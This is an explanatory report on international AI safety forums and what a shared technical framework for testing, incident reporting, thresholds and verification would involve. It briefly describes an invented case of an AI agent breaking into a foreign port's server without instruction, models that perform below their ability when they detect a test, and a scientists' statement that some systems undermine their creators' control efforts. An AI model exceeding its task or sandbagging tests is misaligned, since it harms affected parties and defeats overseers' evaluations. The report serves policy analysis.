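# International AI safety dialogues and the prospects for a universal technical framework

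## What would a universal technical framework for AI safety contain?

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. Governments, scientists and companies have discussed it in a growing number of international meetings since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Such meetings could produce a technical framework consisting of a set of shared terms, test methods, incident reports, risk thresholds and compliance checks.

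No universal technical framework for AI safety exists. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, found in its *Preliminary Report* that countries have no comparable standards for testing AI and coordinate little across borders. One proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, called for a framework centred on the United Nations, with multilateral regimes in other fields as models.

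### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing data. Because the most capable models keep improving, a fixed definition quickly becomes outdated. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed figure for model size or the computing power used in training.

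An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot, whose answer has no effect until somebody uses it, an agent can send an email or change a file itself, often with little human oversight.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, covers tests done before and after a model's release. Developers run many of these tests. AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, run others. Some governments prefer the word "security", and Britain's institute is now called the AI Security Institute.

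Talks on these matters can be official or unofficial. In an official (track 1) dialogue, governments talk to each other, as the United States and China did about AI in Geneva in May 2024. In an unofficial (track 2) dialogue, experts take part without representing their governments. An example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that has issued consensus statements by scientists. Unlike officials, these experts can't commit a state to anything, but they can usually explore an idea before any government is ready to defend it.

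### Five layers

A technical framework divides into five layers:

1. Common terms: what counts as a frontier model, an agent or an incident.
2. Test methods: how to run an evaluation so that people elsewhere can understand and repeat it.
3. Incident reports: what to record when something goes wrong, whom to tell and how fast.
4. Risk thresholds with agreed responses: the level of capability or risk at which somebody must act, and what they must do.
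5. Verification: ways to check that a claim about an AI system, or about a state's compliance, is true.

This is a working division for comparing forums, and no forum has adopted it. The World Internet Conference, for example, divides the subject into five priorities: evaluation, verification, incident reporting with joint response, the governance of agents and open models, and capacity building. The first three match layers here, but agents and open models are what a framework applies to, and capacity building determines who can use one. The same document includes thresholds in its advice on what to do before releasing a model but doesn't list them as a priority. They are a separate layer here because states could agree on how to measure a danger and still disagree about how much of it to accept.

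### One break-in, followed through the layers

Suppose a company in State A develops a frontier model, and a trading firm in the same country uses an agent built on that model to collect shipping data. The agent finds a flaw in the server of a port operator in State B and, without being told to, uses it to break in and copy some files. This invented case resembles agent incidents from 2026 that are covered later with the talks between the United States and China.

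The two governments first have to agree on what happened, and existing definitions would not help them much. Bengio and colleagues define a cyberattack as a malicious attempt to gain access to a computer system, network or device. No person in this scenario meant harm, so it is unclear whose malice would count. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident by consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. If the agent only copied timetables and left the port running, State A could argue in good faith that no incident took place. But Bengio and colleagues describe incident reporting as covering potentially harmful failures too, so State B would have a case to report.

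Even "systemic risk" has two meanings. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and a model that is good at breaking into networks could well pose one. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for risks that arise when AI changes how people, organisations or societies work, and they note that the two definitions conflict. A treaty clause on systemic risk might therefore cover the port case under one definition but not the other.

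Loosely defined terms also make AI incident statistics hard to compare. Using data from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the World Internet Conference reported about 400 documented AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives a figure of 370 incidents in 2025, taken from another database, the AI Risk Repository. The periods and sources differ, but a gap of about twentyfold suggests that the two projects count different things as incidents.

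With terms settled, a shared test might have exposed the problem before release. Testers could build a copy of a company network, give the agent a task it can finish faster by breaking in, and count how often it does so. The count depends heavily on the set-up. A developer in State A that allows the agent ten minutes and no hacking tools might record no break-ins. An institute in State B that allows a full day and a complete toolkit might record dozens, and both results would be correct. Shared methods fix the time, the tools, the number of attempts and the meaning of "break-in", so that State B can use the results of a test run in State A. Without shared methods, each country has to repeat every test or trust the other's results, and most countries cannot repeat the tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most states, including many advanced economies, lack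 the expertise to assess frontier models.

A test that all states share can still be flawed. The Panel describes models that have memorised the answers to published tests, and models that may perform below their ability when they detect a test. Methods for testing agents are particularly immature. If every state adopted the same flawed method, all of them would be falsely reassured in the same way, so this layer needs a procedure for revising tests as well as for agreeing on them.

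Tests will miss some failures, so reporting matters too. Staff at the port may see only that somebody entered from a rented server abroad. They can't tell that an agent did it or which model it ran on, because the trading firm and the developer in State A hold those records. *Physical AI* (2026), a work on AI that operates in the physical world, lists what practical cooperation would include: common incident categories, event records that different countries' systems can read, reliable identification of the model, notifications across borders and coordinated corrective updates. In the port case, State B would learn from a notification what had happened. Once the model was identified, other countries would know what to look for, so their port operators wouldn't first learn of the problem from their own break-ins. An update would fix the fault for every user of that model.

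An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another about a serious AI incident. An incident database, where speed matters less, collects many cases so that researchers can find patterns. Few countries have national reporting systems that could supply either one. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in fewer than 30 per cent of them, or at most seven. The sample was not meant to represent the world, but there is little reason to expect other countries to do much better.

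Even a good reporting system would miss some incidents. If the developer had published the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output), anybody could run a copy on their own machines, and the developer would be unable to see what the copy did. It may also be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer, as *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes. A workable report would have to record the facts before anyone settles that question.

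A framework would need risk thresholds because knowing about the break-in doesn't oblige anyone to act. Bengio and colleagues define a risk threshold as a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specific action when a system exceeds it. One threshold could apply before release. If a model broke into defended networks without instruction in more than a stated share of trials, the developer would have to add safeguards and test it again. Another could apply after release and determine when a company's problem becomes a matter for governments. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) addresses this second kind of threshold and cites the international rules for aviation accidents and disease outbreaks.

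Companies already have safety thresholds, but each wrote its own. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), they did so ad hoc and with limited justification, and outsiders often cannot compare or audit the results. A company can therefore defend a fast release while claiming to meet much the same commitments as its competitors. The paper proposes a common minimum floor and a shared procedure for measuring it. Both are necessary, since states that accept the same limit but measure it differently have agreed on little more than a number. A floor also leaves any state free to set stricter limits.

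Finally, State A announces that the developer has withdrawn the faulty version and that the new one passes the agreed test. State B has to decide whether to believe this. To verify the claim, an outside laboratory could repeat the test, inspectors could confirm that the model on sale is the one the laboratory examined, or both governments could examine tamper-resistant logs of what the agent did. Little such verification exists today. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that developers set their own thresholds without external verification and that assurance of safety depends largely on their goodwill. A friendly government might accept that, but a rival would suspect that State A had quietly kept the faulty version for its own use, and would have less reason to hold back its own models.

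The later layers depend on the earlier ones. A report is hard to use without common terms, a threshold means little without a common test, and an inspector needs a specific promise to check. But states could still benefit from the earlier layers alone. If A and B shared only terms and reports, the port operator would at least learn which model had entered its server.

### Breadth and depth

Breadth refers to who takes part in a framework, and depth to how much the participants specify and how much of that they carry out. The two are easy to confuse because a statement with dozens of signatures looks like a bigger achievement than a test that two laboratories ran together.

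*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), a study of which safety research rival states can safely share, makes a related distinction between coordination and collaboration. Parties coordinate when they acknowledge shared views, or when they agree to common goals and pursue them independently and in parallel. They collaborate when they pursue a shared goal jointly. Cooperation covers both. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI so that it does good, without any joint effort to act on that intent. Its example of collaboration is a joint research and testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. The paper notes that scholars don't agree on how to use these words.

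In those two examples the broader effort is also the shallower one, which is common but not necessary. States could each enforce the same detailed test at home, and the arrangement would be deep even though they were only coordinating. This matters for a universal framework because joint work between rivals exposes secrets in a way that parallel work may not. *Physical AI* favours a similar approach, in which countries seek compatible safety evidence and ways of investigating accidents but keep their own laws and power to approve products.

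### Two tests of "universal"

In this report, a framework is universal if any state can join it and every state where developers build the most capable models has joined.

The first test is whether states can take part in practice, as well as having a formal right to sign. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Many of them have no laboratory that could run a frontier evaluation, so a framework that admitted only states able to test models would exclude them. These states could still report incidents and receive warnings, and the port in the example might well be in one of them.

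For the second test, the United States and China matter most in 2026. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the Panel. By its figures, American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15 per cent.

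The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has lower totals for the same year: 50 American models, 30 Chinese and five South Korean, with one each for Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. It uses a February 2026 snapshot of a list that the research group Epoch AI keeps extending, which may explain some of the difference. The order is the same in both counts. Neither count is limited to frontier models, because Epoch also includes models for their historical significance or for how often other researchers cite them. South Korea's five models therefore make it a candidate to watch, but they don't make it a frontier state.

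The test refers to states that host developers because private firms produced more than 90 per cent of notable models in 2025 by both counts. A government that joins must therefore be able to make its companies run the tests and file the reports. The list of necessary members could also grow. If a new frontier developer emerged elsewhere, its home state would need to join. A framework that verified compliance by tracking AI chips would also need the places that control chip production, above all Taiwan, where a single company makes almost every leading AI chip.

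## Which forums exist, and which countries belong to each?

Nine forums, or families of forums, matter for a shared technical framework. Only two, the United Nations and the G20 group of large economies, include all four of the United States, China, India and Russia. In the table below, "yes" means a country is a member or has signed the forum's main text. The last column is a judgement of which layers each forum's texts or work have touched, even lightly.

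| Forum | Members | Legal form | US | China | India | Russia | Layers touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | No fixed members; 28 countries and the EU signed in 2023, 86 countries in 2026 | Conferences with non-binding declarations | Yes, except Paris | Yes, except Seoul | Yes | Signed none of the first three | Common terms; thresholds, as an aim in 2024 |
| The Network | 9 countries and the EU | Cooperation between government institutes, without a treaty | Yes | No | No | No | Test methods |
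| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Process under a General Assembly resolution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common terms |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Intergovernmental organisation under a treaty | No | Yes | No | Yes | Common terms and test methods, as aims |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 7 countries and the EU | Non-binding principles and code of conduct | Yes | No | No | No | Test methods and incident reports, through companies |
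| OECD and Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 38 countries in the OECD; 44 in GPAI at their 2024 merger | Treaty-based organisation with non-binding AI principles | Yes | No | GPAI only | No | Common terms; incident reports |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Open to the Council's 46 members, the EU and some other states | Treaty that binds states once they ratify it | Signed | No | No | No | Common terms; parts of thresholds and verification |
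| BRICS | 11 countries | Informal group with non-binding declarations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common terms, through standards |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Informal group with non-binding declarations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Common terms |

No forum covers all five layers. The forums that include all the main rivals have mostly limited themselves to common terms. The Network works on test methods, but China, India and Russia are not members.

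### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no fixed membership. The host government chooses whom to invite, and each guest decides whether to sign the closing declaration. None of the declarations is legally binding.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, and the European Union signed a declaration at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British government had invited China despite objections from some Conservative politicians, but did not invite Russia. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that they would study the risks together, but they set no tests or limits. On the second day, a smaller group of governments met the heads of AI companies to discuss how states might test new models before release. Talks on shared test methods therefore began without China,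 whose companies, along with those of the United States, build most of the leading models.

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in May 2024, which produced two main government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, which made innovation and inclusivity equal aims with safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the statement that Bucknall and colleagues use as their example of coordination. India signed it, while China sent a delegation to the ministers' meeting but did not sign. Companies also made safety commitments at Seoul.

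The Seoul summit came closer to setting shared risk thresholds than any other summit has. Ministers there agreed to prepare proposals for the next summit, in France, on the point at which a frontier model's risks would become severe without safeguards.

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which produced no such thresholds. Its closing statement was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and mostly covered access for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

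The British and American governments seem to have objected to the same text for nearly opposite reasons. British officials said that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The American government published no detailed objection, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, and that nobody would win the future of AI by worrying about safety. Changing the text to satisfy Britain might well have made it less acceptable to the United States.

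Both governments signed again in February 2026, at India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. India announced 88 signatories, including China, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations. The declaration was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI through wider access to computing power, training for workers and cooperation in science. It also addressed safety, as one of its voluntary projects was a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He could still accept the declaration because it created no such governance.

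Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

India has signed at every summit. The United States and China have signed the same text only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi. The Bletchley text was about the dangers of AI and the New Delhi text was largely about access to it, and neither set a test or a limit. The number of signatories has grown from 28 countries to 86. Governments may sign more readily when they have to commit to less on safety, but later hosts also invited many more governments, so nobody knows how many of the 86 would have signed the Bletchley text if Britain had asked them.

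### Forums that include the main rivals

Every UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 (Russian text: *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025) is the Dialogue's legal basis and also set up the 40-member scientific panel. The Dialogue formally passes both tests of a universal forum, because any state can attend and every state with frontier developers is a UN member. But it is a forum for discussion, and attending does not oblige a state to test or report anything.

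The G20 is much smaller but includes the same four powers. At Osaka in 2019 its leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from those of the OECD, including one on robustness, security and safety. China, India and Russia thereby accepted wording from an organisation to which none of them belonged. This is useful evidence about common terms, the first layer. Rivals could adopt the same language without joining each other's organisations, as long as the members of a forum they shared agreed to copy it. However, the principles are very general, and agreeing that AI should be safe falls far short of agreeing on what counts as an incident.

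Shared membership has not prevented disputes within the G20. The United States boycotted the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg, where the other leaders focused on AI for development in Africa. It then took over the presidency for 2026 and planned a leaders' summit for mid-December in Miami, to which President Trump said he would not invite South Africa. A technical agreement that depended on the G20 would be vulnerable to disputes unrelated to AI.

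BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, includes China, India and Russia but not the United States. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, describes the group's recent work on AI in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion article for the newspaper *Kommersant*. She writes that the leaders' Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026 brought AI into the group's sectoral projects and confirmed an earlier leaders' statement on global AI governance. Members have begun to coordinate on standards and intellectual property. They are also setting up a training platform, a network of business incubators, an innovation fund and a research repository. Most of this is economic cooperation, and BRICS has no permanent institution for AI.

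Sytnik expects WAICO to fill that gap, but BRICS is divided over it. Seven of the 11 members have signed the WAICO agreement: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. In the Delhi Declaration, BRICS leaders welcomed the annual Shanghai AI conference but did not mention WAICO, which China had founded just before the conference. Sytnik thinks India has kept its distance from the Chinese-founded body because it wants to represent the global South itself. She thinks India might join if WAICO gave members real influence over decisions. The matter may come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

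### Forums led by the United States and its allies

Japan launched the Hiroshima Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. The seven members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the EU agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. A looser Friends Group, for governments that support the principles, began in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions. The group brings more governments into the process but doesn't deepen it much, because supporting the principles involves much less than helping to write them. The related reporting scheme relies on companies to describe their own practices.

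The OECD, which runs that scheme, has 38 member countries, most of them rich. In July 2024 it merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an initiative that Canada and France had proposed. The combined partnership kept the GPAI name and had 44 member countries, made up of the OECD's 38 plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. GPAI is the only standing body in this group that includes both the United States and India, but China and Russia are not members.

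Still, the OECD influences terminology well beyond its member countries. It defines an AI system roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use nearly the same definition, so they can at least apply to nearly the same systems. The OECD has also worked on how to define and record AI incidents, an area with fewer common terms.

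The Council of Europe's convention is a treaty, unlike the other Western texts. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states and is separate from the EU. It expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The convention covers AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and opened for signature in September 2024. The United Kingdom, the EU, Israel and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The convention comes into force once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council.

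A party to the convention must have measures to assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy. It must also consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, and report to the other parties on what it has done. These duties resemble thresholds and verification, but each government sets its own limits and reports on its own compliance. The convention also has large gaps. It covers public authorities and private firms acting for them, but each party may choose how to address risks from other private firms. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

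A binding treaty can still fall well short of universal. In the port case from the previous section, the agent belonged to a private trading firm. Whether the convention's own obligations applied to that firm would depend on a choice State A had made years before. If State B were outside the Council of Europe and had not helped to draft the convention, it could join only after every existing party agreed to invite it.

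### Who belongs to the Network and to WAICO

The United States belongs to the Network and China to WAICO, and neither belongs to both. These are the two states that matter most for the second test of universality.

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (December 2025). At the San Diego meeting described in the release, the members dropped "safety institutes" from the Network's name and made Britain its coordinator. The membership was the same when they met in Seoul in 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In Seoul, the members presented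 their first joint guidance on evaluation.

WAICO held its signing ceremony in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and has grown since. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports 29 founding signatories and names officials from Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, as well as China's foreign minister. The ministry describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

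A complete list of the 29 appears in a less official place, Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, on an entertainment site. By region, it reads:

- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia.
- Asia: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.
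- Europe and Latin America: Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela.

Other sources support much of this list. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional body for communications authorities, confirms Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan as well as Kazakhstan and Russia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relies on the Chinese outlet Caixin, includes Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia and Venezuela among the founders. *China Plants The Flag*, from the newsletter AI Central, adds Kenya, Malaysia, Serbia and South Africa. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Cuba and counts 10 African and 12 Asian signatories, which matches the list.

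That gives 19 of the 29 names, including China, some support outside the entertainment site. The other ten are Algeria, Cambodia, Congo, Lesotho, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Oman, Senegal and Zambia. The matching regional totals make a serious error unlikely, unless the magazine and the site used the same list. It is unclear from the list which of the two states called Congo signed, but the count is the same either way.

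Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The two English accounts of these signings, Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) and EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), list the same eight countries but give different names for several officials.

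Those eight bring the total to 37. Sytnik notes that by 12 August China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* for the state news agency Xinhua, report that his ministry repeated that number on 9 November. The remaining founder does not appear in the list of 29 or in the accounts of the later signings.

No member of the G7 or the EU has signed, and neither has Australia, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out* (2026). In November 2026, China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*.

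### How far the two memberships overlap

To compare the two bodies with the UN's membership, we count the EU's seat in the Network as its 27 member states. France also has its own seat, but it is already counted among the 27. The other eight members are Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which brings the total to 35 states.

WAICO had 29 founders on the day of the ceremony, and the other body included 35 states. Kenya was the only state in both, so together they covered 63 of the 193 UN members, or about a third. China now counts 38 founders, which raises the total to 72, or 37 per cent, and leaves 121 UN members in neither body.

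The total of 72 could be off by one or two. It assumes that the unnamed founder is a UN member outside the Network. The evidence that Kenya belongs to WAICO comes from the entertainment site and the AI Central newsletter. If both are wrong, the two bodies have no known member in common and the total is 73. Either way, the two large groups share almost no members.

Counting the EU as 27 states makes a bigger difference, because it includes countries such as Estonia and Portugal that are represented only through the EU's seat. If only countries with their own seats count, the Network has nine countries and the combined total falls from 72 to 46. The higher figure better shows where an agreement between the two bodies might apply, since the EU can make rules for all its members, while the lower one is closer to the number of governments that would negotiate it.

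India and Switzerland, the hosts of the 2026 and 2027 summits, belong to neither body, so both are among the 121. This group is different from the 118 countries that, by the UN estimate in the previous section, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. India belongs to GPAI, BRICS and the G20 and has signed a text at every summit, although at Seoul it signed only the ministers' statement. It has stayed out of the two bodies, each of which would place it in working groups with one superpower but not the other.

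More countries have ties to both sides when the other forums are counted. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to GPAI and, if the list of founders is right, to WAICO. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, on the same day as the United States, and the WAICO agreement in 2026. Brazil has done the most to avoid committing to one side. The Rio Times reports that Brazil joined WAICO while its government was advancing an AI bill modelled closely on EU rules.

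States that belong to both the Network and WAICO could pass methods from one to the other. A Kenyan official could take the Network's published guidance on evaluation to a WAICO meeting and propose it as a common standard, without China having to join the Network or the United States having to join WAICO. Something similar happened when the G20 adopted the OECD's principles, but that was in 2019 and the principles were broad. Detailed test methods would be harder to pass on, particularly if some details were secret.

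American policy may also make dual membership riskier. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for AI and chips, in June 2026 and became a founder of WAICO the next month. The WAICO agreement allows this, but Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states could lose their place in the American coalition if they also join a competing Chinese system. In August, *China urges Indonesia to back global AI initiative amid US rivalry* (Sajid, 2026) described reports that the United States planned to send a letter warning countries that had signed the US "AI Opportunity Statement" against initiatives with incompatible requirements. A Chinese spokesman answered that countries had the right to choose their own partners and AI models.

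In Sytnik's account the warning was still a draft, so it is too early to say that countries must choose. If Washington did enforce it, Kazakhstan would probably be the first test. Singapore may already be weighing the risk. It belongs to both the Network and Pax Silica, and was still considering an invitation to WAICO when Sytnik wrote. If it signed, the number of countries in both the Network and WAICO would rise from one to two.

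### Members on paper and in practice

The number of members can overstate what a forum can do, partly because some may not yet be legally bound. WAICO's 38 founders have signed its founding agreement, but a state normally becomes bound by such a treaty only when it ratifies or formally accepts it. China was the first to ratify, on 6 November, through a decision by the Standing Committee of its national legislature, the NPC (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Many other founders had not completed the procedure when Sytnik wrote her article.

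Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026). The site gives that date for both the government decree and the agreement itself, so it is unclear whether the agreement is yet in force among all the states that have ratified it. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under President Biden, but the signature does not by itself bind the country to the convention's rules.

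Attendance is a poor guide to membership too. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the July conference where WAICO began, but only 29 countries signed. Some of the others may have come for the trade fair or to hear what China was offering, and Bangladesh later chose to be an observer. Members also sometimes stay away, as the United States did from the G20 in Johannesburg.

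Members may also join for different reasons. AI Central cites an academic study from June 2026 that compared WAICO with 15 other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones made development central to its agenda. Many founders may therefore have joined to get training and technology, with little interest in frontier safety. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics and argued for fair access to models and computing power. They also called for action against the military use of AI, although according to Sytnik, WAICO's agreement limits the organisation to civilian uses.

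Staff and money are even harder to judge from a membership list. When Britain became the Network's coordinator, its announcement included no joint budget or staff numbers. The Network can draw on its members' institutes, but these differ greatly in size, and membership doesn't show how many evaluators a country can spare for joint work. WAICO will have a secretariat and a council in which each member has one vote. Sytnik reports that it can take annual contributions and, with the council's approval, voluntary donations from states, companies and individuals, as well as income from joint projects. The agreement doesn't limit one donor's share or require a public register of what the organisation receives. A single government or company could therefore pay for most of the secretariat's work while holding one of 38 votes or no vote.

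## What have scientists from rival countries agreed on?

The American and Chinese governments have signed the same AI summit declaration only twice. Scientists from the two countries have signed five joint statements on AI safety since October 2023. They have also worked together on two assessments of the evidence and on a list of research priorities. Four processes produced these texts:

- The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, where, as its lead writer Stephen Clare told China Daily, governments had little agreement on the technical facts. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.
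- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026.
- The five International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) each ended with a signed statement.
- The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities from a conference in April 2025, with a second edition from a conference in May 2026.

### Who chooses the scientists

Governments have a direct but limited role in the International AI Safety Report. Thirty countries backed the 2024 interim version. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel, according to Bengio and colleagues. The 29 countries included China, India, Japan, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, but not Russia.

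The United States was also missing. It had backed the 2025 edition but declined to back this one, as the Report's chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed on publication. The Report still lost little American expertise, since researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

The UN Panel has a wider political base. Its members come from all five UN regions, and the General Assembly appoints them after the secretary-general proposes them. The UN reportedly had more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 places. Members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which left them less than three months before publication.

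No government selects the participants in the Dialogues. Four scientists convened the first one: Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series.

Singapore's government organised both conferences behind the Singapore Consensus. The first edition drew on more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean government AI institutes and a Chinese state research academy also took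 part, but the list includes no American government body.

### Who reviews the text, and what happens to disagreement

The International AI Safety Report has the most elaborate review process. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to companies, civil society organisations, a group of senior scientists and the governments' nominees. The writers consider all the comments and decide which to accept, so a government's nominee can object to a sentence but can't veto it. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summaries line by line.

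Bengio and colleagues state that their report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or even of any individual writer. China nominated an adviser, but that does not mean it accepts the findings. Where the experts are unsure, the report usually gives a range of possibilities. For example, it considers a plateau, steady improvement and a dramatic acceleration in AI progress all plausible up to 2030.

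The UN Panel has a mandate to analyze risks and opportunities without undue optimism or pessimism. Like the International AI Safety Report, its assessment is meant to inform governments' decisions, but member states are free to ignore it.

In Singapore, the writers started with proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. They sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants, revised it several times, and kept the points that had broad support. This method finds common ground efficiently, but it hides how many participants opposed each proposal that was left out.

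Scientists at the Dialogues show agreement by signing a statement, so each must accept or reject it as a whole. This makes support easy to count, but the count leaves out anyone who attended without signing or did not attend.

### The five Dialogue statements

The series' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, names the signatories of the first three statements. A copy of the site, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, has the fullest list for Shanghai. The two pages' lists for the earlier meetings differ by a name or two, so the totals below are approximate.

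| Meeting | Central wording | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | "Coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance is critical" | About 20, including the four founders and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" | About 25, including Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI |
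| Venice, September 2024 | States should "recognize AI safety as a global public good" | Just over 30, including former Irish president Mary Robinson and researchers from Anthropic and Zhipu AI |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts" | About 32, including Hinton and two staff of a Chinese state research academy |
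| London, April 2026 | The spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse is a "common threat" that states should work to prevent | Includes the four founders |

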